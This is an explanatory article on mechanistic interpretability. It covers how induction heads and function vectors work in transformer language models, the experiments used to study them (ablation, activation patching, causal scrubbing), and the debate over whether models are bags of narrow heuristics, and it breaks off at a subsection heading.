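# Induction Heads and Function Vectors as General-Purpose Mechanisms in Language Models

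## Attention heads, in-context learning and the heuristic account

Induction heads and function vectors are mechanisms inside transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. A function vector is an internal activation that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and can make the model perform that task in another prompt. Both discoveries come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. They bear on a dispute in that field over whether a language model is more than a large collection of narrow rules, each tied to particular inputs.

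### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position, which the layers update, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every component reads from it and adds a result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and converts these scores into probabilities.

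Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, without reading the others: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. If h is the residual stream that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the stream that comes out is

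h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the final vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP block across all layers. Researchers can therefore ask what any single component contributed. Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads alone, spread over 32 layers.

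A head's work splits into two halves. One half sets where the head looks. At position i the head multiplies the residual vector xᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a "query", and it multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position up to i by a matrix W_K to get a "key". The product of query and key is a score for that pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d )

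Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Softmax makes the weights positive, makes them sum to 1 and exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a moderate lead in score gives one position nearly all the attention.

The other half sets what the head writes. The head takes the average of the vectors it attends to, weighted by A, and multiplies it by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, which together form the value-output matrix:

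outputᵢ = W_O W_V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position i. The value-output matrix is fixed after training, so the same vector, attended to with the same weight, always produces the same contribution. Elhage and colleagues found that small models make mistakes for this reason. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output from attending to "keep" is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at".

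A model with one layer of heads and no MLP blocks can do little more than look up such word combinations. With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first, which makes induction heads possible. In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt to do a task better without changing the model's weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of conceiving and measuring it.

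Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives when each prompt shows several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. For example, the correct continuation of "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" is "late". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measure it on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten solved pairs and one query. In most of the literature, "in-context learning" means few-shot accuracy.

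Token-loss difference measures in-context learning without a task. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because earlier passages help to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The name "The Dursleys" spans four tokens and appears several times, and a trained model predicts the final token, "leys", much better once it can use an earlier occurrence. They subtracted the average loss at the 50th token of a text from the average loss at the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that a higher number means more help from context, and gave the measure its present name.

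In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the difference was below 0.15 nats early in training and settled at about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability later in the text as near the start, in the geometric average.

Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it is more general and does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledge that it cannot isolate any particular behaviour. Recurring names in a long document will lower the loss at the 500th token even if the model learns no task from the document. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures respond to the removal of different heads, and they think the choice of measure is the main reason studies have disagreed about which heads matter.

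Neither number measures all of in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) proposes that any sequence in which context non-trivially lowers later loss elicits a form of in-context learning. On that view, few-shot prompts are a fairly narrow case, in which every example has the same relation between input and output. A mechanism could therefore fully explain few-shot accuracy and still leave much of a model's use of context unexplained.

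### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is one of two kinds of experiment that supply most of the evidence about what a component does. The researcher removes a component's output while the model runs and measures what gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varied from prompt to prompt and keeps the constant part. Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation because zeros can push the rest of the model into states unlike any it normally enters, and the damage might then come from the unusual input rather than the missing information.

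Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark. It doesn't show where the model handles whatever the two prompts have in common, such as being in English or asking for a location. To find where the model stores the language, one would patch from an Italian version of the sentence instead.

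Copying activations from a working run into a broken one (denoising) shows which of them are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one (noising) shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two directions of patching are not symmetric. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply correct input. Restoring A alone in the broken run doesn't fix the answer, since B is still wrong, but corrupting either one in the working run makes the answer wrong. If C needs correct input from only one of them, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting just one does no harm.

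The second arrangement occurs in real models. Some contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was not contributing.

A component can also pass a patching test for sufficiency even when it depends on other components to produce the behaviour. In another of their examples, an invented circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the pair. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already includes the head's contribution. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test, which corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and checks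 whether the behaviour survives. They say a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an ablation or patching experiment, which yields an average effect over a set of prompts, does not establish that a particular answer would have failed without the component. Nor can it show that the component is the only route to the behaviour. They also note that adding a vector, such as a function vector, can give researchers predictable control over the output even if the model does not ordinarily use that vector. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

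All these results also hold only for the prompts tested. That restriction is a minor problem in most studies but the central difficulty when the claim is that a mechanism is general.

### The heuristic account

A narrow heuristic is a learned rule that applies only to a limited input pattern. Elhage and colleagues found clear examples in their one-layer models, such as a rule that makes "nes" more likely after "K" when "Israel" has appeared earlier, as in "Knesset". The heuristic account holds that a model's abilities consist of many such rules combined. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a strong form of this account, in which networks learn simple local functions such as lookups and if-then rules, later layers build on the outputs of earlier ones, and a model handles new inputs by combining its rules in ways that did not occur in training.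 The account allows for search and planning, provided that heuristics carry them out, and there is evidence for it from models that do arithmetic or play the board game Othello. The pure version holds that a model contains only heuristics, while a weaker version also allows some general components that the model uses across many inputs and tasks.

The pure version is hard to test without a firm meaning for "narrow". The LessWrong post concedes that almost anything decomposes into heuristics if the bag of heuristics can be infinitely large. It also counts any simple function as a heuristic, which would include "repeat whatever followed this token last time", a rule that applies to every token. The post quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who described systems trained by reinforcement learning as a "grab bag of heuristics" and expected the heuristics to become more general as systems grew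 more powerful. If a heuristic can be arbitrarily general, the two versions no longer differ, because the difference between them is whether some of the rules apply far beyond any particular kind of input.

### Four tests of generality

Four tests make that question concrete. A single mechanism that clearly works on unrestricted content would refute the pure version of the heuristic account. The weaker version would survive, and the remaining issue would be how much of the model's work the general components do.

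A mechanism passes the test of arbitrary content if it works whatever fills the slots in its pattern. Olsson and colleagues claim that induction heads do this, since their rule for completing a repeated pair A B applies "regardless of what A and B are". They check the claim on sequences of completely random tokens, repeated once, where a memorised table of common phrases would not help.

A mechanism might pass that test and still serve only one purpose, so it also helps to check whether several tasks causally depend on it, by ablating or patching the same component on different tasks. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score, the effect of an intervention on one behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. A general mechanism should score low, but so does a component whose removal breaks the model. A good study therefore also removes an equal number of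 randomly chosen heads for comparison.

The transfer test moves an activation into a new context and checks whether it still does the same thing there. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why this must be tested separately. It studies three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple computations. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disabling five heads cut the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's own activation across the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from its removal. Moving that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something broad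 about the prompt, not the operation.

None of the heads Quirke tested passed, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The method can detect a portable state when one exists, because adding a function vector to prompts that did not specify the task raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800.

The last test is whether a mechanism plays the same role in each task. Two tasks may depend on the same head for different reasons, in which case the overlap is weak evidence of a shared method. Ablation cannot settle this, because it shows only that removing the head hurts performance. Researchers have to compare what the head attends to in each task, what it writes, and which other components use the result. Quirke's work shows how a label can mislead. The Qwen head that dominated the arithmetic results had almost all its effect at the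 answer positions, where it supported the answer text. Further controls showed that the damage from removing it was not specific to arithmetic.

These tests concern how general a mechanism is within one model, not whether it exists in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when findings from one model carry over to another.

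## How an induction head matches and copies

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines an induction head's task exactly. At each position, the output is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if the current token has not occurred before. Elhage and colleagues discovered heads that do this in 2021, in a two-layer attention-only model, and worked out the mechanism from the model's weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied these heads in larger models, where they could not read the mechanism from the weights, so they defined the heads by their behaviour.

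### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and now reads "Mrs Durs". The name splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the current token is the second "urs" and the correct next token is "ley". Two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position just before and copies what it finds there into a part of the residual stream that the tokens' own vectors hardly use. After this layer, the vector at the first "ley" contains both the token "ley" and a record that the previous token was "urs". All the other positions have similar records.

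The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "urs", it forms its query from that token. Its key matrix reads the part of the residual stream that holds the records, so the key at each position represents the preceding token. The query for "urs" therefore matches the key at the first "ley", and the head attends there. Its value-output matrix then reads the token "ley" itself and writes a vector that raises the logit of "ley".

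In symbols, let xⱼ be the token vector at position j, and let P be the value-output matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the residual stream at j is roughly xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁. Leaving out the division by √d, the induction head's score for attending from i to j is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K P xⱼ₋₁)

The left-hand term compares the current token with the candidate and matters little in an induction head. The right-hand term compares the current token with the candidate's predecessor and is large when the two are the same. This requires a later head to compute its keys from the output of an earlier one, which Elhage and colleagues named key composition, or K-composition. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or values, but induction in their two-layer model depended on K-composition.

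The token at position j thus has almost no influence on whether the head attends to it, but it determines what the head writes. When nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights. If it is right, the matrix that compares tokens should give a high score when the two tokens are the same, and the matrix that copies should raise the logit of the attended token. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues, which means that some combinations of tokens raise their own scores. When the researchers plotted all the heads by how positive their two sets of eigenvalues were, every induction head fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They had selected these heads for strong composition with the first layer, but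 that composition could just as well have been negative. Positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies on average, so it may still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

The circuit is easier to see in a smaller model that Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained for *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The model has two layers with one head each and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It sees a list of items and their labels, followed by one of the items, and must give that item's label. There are so few tokens and positions that the researchers could display the attention score for every possible pair. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. The second layer matches the current item against what the first layer retrieved, and the output layer produces the label at the matching position. The weights contain little else apart from some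 noise left over from training.

### From match score to prediction

Softmax determines how cleanly the head picks out the match. Suppose there are ten candidate positions, one with a match score of 6 and nine with scores of 0. The attention on the match is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 403.4 / 412.4 ≈ 0.98

and each of the other positions gets about 0.002. With a match score of 4, the attention on the match is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 54.6 / 63.6, or about 0.86, and each of the others gets about 0.016. What the head writes shrinks in proportion. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5, the head raises it by about 4.9 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

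In longer texts, a match needs a higher score to keep the same share of attention. Among 1,000 candidates, a single match with a score of 6 gets only 0.29 of the attention, because the small weights on the other 999 add up. To keep 0.98, the match would need a score of about 10.7.

If "Mrs" has appeared twice, followed once by "Dursley" and once by "Potter", both positions match equally well. If each scores 6 and eight other positions score 0, each match gets about 0.495 of the attention, and the head promotes both names equally. An earlier head that attends further back can break the tie by letting the induction head compare more than one preceding token. If a match on one token scores 4, a match on two tokens scores 6, and eight other positions score 0, the longer match gets 0.87 of the attention and the shorter one 0.12.

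### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions. No earlier head has moved information into the vector at "ley", so its key is the same whether the preceding token was "urs" or something else. Induction requires a score that depends on the preceding token.

One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that help with names that are tokenized differently depending on whether a space comes first. " Ralph" with a space is a single token, while "Ralph" without one splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". Unlike induction, this requires the model to learn a separate association for each name.

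Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. Mixing the keys gives the head the information about the preceding token that a previous-token head would otherwise provide. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from context, whereas in models with two or more layers the heads appear abruptly early in training. With mixed keys, one-layer models also developed substantial in-context learning, measured by the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens, so the lack of information about the preceding token had been what limited them.

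Sanford and colleagues proved a more general limit, which holds however a one-layer model computes its queries, keys and values. For a one-layer model with h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of numerical precision to do the task, the product h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and its precision need only grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

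The proof uses the model to send a message. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants one of them. Alice can send only one message and doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so her message must be at least k bits long. The model's input sequence contains Alice's bits, each preceded by a token that Bob chooses. He chooses a question mark for the bit he wants and a 0 for every other bit. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that performs induction will output the bit Bob wants.

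In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can summarise her bits' contribution to that average as one vector and one total weight, which takes roughly m·p bits per head. If the model always answered correctly, Bob could use these summaries to recover any of the k bits, so together they must contain at least about k bits. The argument fails with a second layer, because the vectors at Alice's positions then also contain information from Bob's tokens, and Alice can no longer compute the summary alone.

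The theorem concerns how model size must grow with text length, and it does not rule out induction in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models had 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Even at one bit of precision, the product of heads, vector length and precision is 9,216, which exceeds the text length. The evidence that such models do not learn induction in practice comes from training them.

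### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. The researcher draws N random tokens, repeats them in the same order and runs the model on the result. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula

I = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, where n = N and i runs from N + 1 to 2N − 1

and aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention from position i to position j. A token at position i in the second copy first occurred at i − N, so the token that followed it is at i − N + 1. The sum leaves out the final position, whose token had no successor within the first copy.

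With five tokens, the text is A B C D E A B C D E. The score is the average attention from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on for four pairs. If the four weights are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75, the score is 0.85. On a sequence of 1,000 tokens repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.0007, so even a modest score is far above chance.

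The details vary between studies. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times, leave out the most and least common tokens, and average over ten such texts. Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the head's total attention. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls its version the next-token matching score and weights attention by the size of the value vectors, so that attention sinks, which have small value vectors, count for little.

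An induction head must also copy, which a separate score measures. For each attended token, Olsson and colleagues computed how much the head's output raises that token's logit compared with the logits of the other tokens in the sample, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and on ordinary text it helps with translation. Both scores are continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the thresholds a researcher sets. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, were above both of its thresholds.

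Random tokens test copying better than ordinary text, which gives a model other ways to predict the next token. After "Harry", a model can predict "Potter" from memory. A head might also attend to an earlier "Potter" only because it is a plausible next word. In a random sequence, memorized phrases don't help because every token is equally likely to come next until the sequence repeats. Olsson and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a lookup table covering every ordered pair would need about 4.3 billion entries.

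A head that scores highly on both measures therefore passes the test of arbitrary content, at least for the kinds of token sampled. The scores are averages, which can hide exceptions, and Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialise in certain tokens. The result still counts against the pure heuristic account, though the rule applies only where something in the text repeats.

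### Causal scrubbing of a two-layer model

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a method called causal scrubbing to test how much of an induction head's behaviour the two-head circuit explains. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that some of the information flowing through the model is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing replaces that information with the corresponding activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's loss should not change.

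Their model had two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from the attention patterns, and measured loss after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the average loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored hypotheses against this rise of 0.053. A hypothesis that kept the loss at 0.160 would explain 100 percent of the rise, and one that left it at 0.213 would explain none.

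In the simple description, the queries come only from the current token, the keys only from the previous-token head reading the token just before, and the values only from the attended token. These three claims preserved 51, 79 and 90 percent of the effect, respectively, when tested separately, and 35 percent when tested together. The researchers then broadened the hypothesis in steps.

| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
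|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical output of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain came from the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current position, so they change each token's vector in a predictable way before it reaches the second layer. The induction heads evidently use this changed vector. Allowing the last three tokens helped because the heads respond more strongly to longer matches.

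Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. This has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone, since identical tokens have identical vectors at that stage. With these heads counted as attending to the current token, the hypothesis explained almost all of what the queries do. The last step concerned the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. At "ve" in "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

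Three of these additions fill in how the model prepares its queries and keys, while matching longer sequences changes the rule. All of them keep the basic sequence of shifting, matching and copying. The figures apply only to the chosen tokens, and the hypotheses explained less when the researchers measured loss on all tokens. The percentages are not true fractions, since a bad hypothesis can score below zero.

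A less strict test supported the simple circuit more strongly. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing only the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token preserved 99 percent of its effect on the loss. Making the induction head attend only to exact one-token matches, or otherwise to the first token, preserved about 65 percent of its effect, and adding two-token matches raised this to about 75 percent. The test did not change the contents of the queries, keys or values, so it could not detect what the other first-layer heads contributed to them. Like causal scrubbing, it suggests that longer matches matter.

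Elhage and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after fixing a software bug that had hidden part of the composition in their original model. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### The circuit in larger models

Parts of the circuit are visible in models thousands of times larger than these. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. For 248 heads that read information through their keys, Oskin used the weights to identify which earlier head contributed most. In 167 cases, that head was in the first two layers. These early heads gave an average of 0.49 of their attention to the previous token, compared with 0.018 for heads in general. Key composition predicts this pattern,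 but Oskin inferred it from weights and attention without ablating any head.

The preference for longer matches also appears at this scale. On passages from novels, a position that followed a one-token match got 1.7 times as much attention as other positions at the same distance. The ratio was 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. In one head in the middle of the model, it rose from 21 after a one-token match to 176 after a two-token match. These heads therefore respond to more than the single-token match in the usual description.

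Ablation evidence from models of this kind is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three open models and measured how often each correctly continued a repeated sequence. Accuracy fell from 4.05 percent to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00 percent to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80 to 0.30 percent in OLMoE. The circuit predicts a drop, but accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. Removing random heads instead also cut OLMoE's accuracy, to 1.30 percent.

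On ordinary prose, induction takes up little of a model's attention. Oskin found that, excluding attention sinks, only 1.7 percent of Mistral-7B's attention went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one. This share is a poor guide to how much induction matters, because there is nothing useful to repeat at most positions in a novel. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head departs from a prediction based on its average behaviour. Induction heads ranked in the bottom third on natural text, but on repeated text the departures of four of them increased more than those of any other head.

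### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" has two definitions. The mechanistic definition, from the 2021 paper, is the second head of the two-head circuit. The behavioural definition, from the 2022 paper, is any head that does well at prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. In the small attention-only models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the behavioural scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights, so both definitions apply to mostly the same heads in those models.

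*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by someone who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, argues that many readers confuse the mechanism with the behaviour. They learn the circuit from the small model, read that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large ones, and conclude that researchers know how the heads in large models work. The post mentions a glossary by Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers, that avoids the confusion by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour.

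A high prefix-matching score does not establish the mechanism, because other arrangements can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of one in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and brings back that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the position immediately after it. This mechanism works through the queries instead of the keys, and the prefix-matching score does not distinguish it from the key-based mechanism. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe the two-head circuit as sufficient only in the small model, and say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones.

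The score also doesn't measure what a head does on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads do complicated processing based on meaning and grammar, and fall back on induction when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use. It cites four heads that a study of GPT-2 had linked to identifying who receives something in a sentence. All four rank in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying. Two copy the right name into the prediction, while the other two mainly supply information that later heads use to decide which name to copy.

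The score can also miss heads. In a reply under the post, its author describes replacing the distant part of a text with unrelated material for one GPT-2 head at a time. Some heads with low induction scores depended heavily on that distant context. It was unclear whether they performed some form of induction that random tokens don't trigger or did something else.

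## Induction over words, changing patterns and abstract rules

An ordinary induction head depends on an exact repeat of a token, but much of the repetition in text is looser. A translation repeats a meaning in different tokens, a word such as "San" can be followed by different words in the same document, and a list of examples can repeat a rule while every word changes. Researchers have found heads that handle each of these cases by matching or copying something more abstract than a single token.

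### Copying whole words

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often split into different numbers of tokens. In an example from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English takes two. The paper proposes that models also contain concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name at once.

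They searched for these heads by looking for information that arrives one step early. Each prompt contains a series of random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again and the name's first token. The bird name "waxwing", for example, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the last random token of the second copy, the next two tokens are "w" and "ax". The researchers saved each head's output at this position and patched it into a prompt whose entire first half had been replaced with different random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appeared there. Then they measured how much the patch raised the probability of "ax" one position later. A head that had copied only "w" should make little difference, because the altered prompt already contains the "w".

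The concept copying score is this rise in probability, averaged over 1,024 names. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the rise for the next token. In four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, few if any heads scored high on both measures. Token-level heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-level heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier studies found that models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

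Single heads have small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the later token by only 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next head. Some heads also carried a second random token forward, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. This suggests that the heads copy meaningful units rather than any run of tokens. The stronger evidence comes from ablating many of the heads together.

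For the ablations, the researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with nine of the ten answers filled in. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or plain copies. Another task used lists of random tokens, which the model could only copy verbatim. They mean-ablated the heads with the highest scores, using 1,024 prompts per task.

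In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left copying and capitalisation intact. When token-level heads were removed instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could still copy a list of English words after either ablation, since either group of heads is enough for that task. The researchers call the two groups "routes", by analogy with a theory that people read both by sounding out letters and by recognising whole words.

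The two kinds of heads are less clearly separated in other cases. For words that consist of a single token, removing concept heads does less damage to translation, probably because copying the token and copying the word are then almost the same operation. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token-level heads also harmed performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the two routes may not have fully separated because Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

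After the researchers ablated 32 token-level heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence from its prompt instead of repeating it word for word. "Comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as a one-line expression that does the same thing. The two-route account explains this, since the concept heads still supply the meaning of what comes next but nothing specifies the exact tokens, so the rest of the model picks any wording that fits. The researchers compare the effect to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. One patient with the disorder read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

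These paraphrases are selected examples, and the researchers chose the number of heads because it showed the effect without stopping all copying. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b rewrote the code so that it was equivalent to the original. When asked to reproduce a vocabulary list from the beginning, the ablated OLMo and Pythia models repeated none of the words.

To test what concept heads carry, researchers took the outputs of 80 of them while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and patched those outputs into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore supplied a meaning that the model could express in another language, as the transfer test requires.

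By contrast, patching function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English while keeping the meaning of the German word. The same intervention failed to switch the output from Chinese to Italian, so the division between meaning and language did not hold for every pair. The two groups of heads also overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the same head ranks first for concept copying and for function vectors.

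### Choosing between continuations

When a token has had several successors, an induction head can reproduce their frequencies. Suppose a sequence comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. If "b" has come after "a" three times and "c" has come after it once, a simple estimate gives "b" a probability of 75 percent and "c" 25 percent. A head that attends equally to all four earlier successors divides its attention between "b" and "c" in the same proportions.

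In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on strings from artificial languages and found heads that looked up what had followed the last two tokens, not just the last one. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built on that work in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, asking whether heads in ordinary pretrained models can learn from the prompt which earlier successors to attend to.

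Their test sequences use the same tokens in different orders. With three tokens, the building blocks might be

a b c,  b c a,  c b a

and the sequence strings these blocks together at random. In the middle block, "c" leads to "a". In the last one, it leads to "b". A head that attends to every earlier successor of "c" will promote both, so it needs to know which block it is in. The main experiments used four blocks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times in random order, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version arranged the blocks themselves into larger repeating units. The tokens came at random from the model's vocabulary.

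Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt. Saanum and colleagues identified induction heads by the usual prefix-matching method, then checked how often each one attended to a successor from the correct type of block. Some heads, which the researchers call adaptive, improved as the sequence went on and were mostly in later layers. Others, which they call static, were mostly in earlier layers and attended to successors regardless of the block.

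Both groups have high prefix-matching scores because tokens seldom recur within a single copy of the random test sequence, so a head rarely has to choose between successors. A high score therefore shows that a head can find a successor, but not whether it can pick the right one from several.

Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance on these sequences and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm. The experiment removed adaptive and static heads together, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive ones contribute alone.

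#### How the heads identify the context

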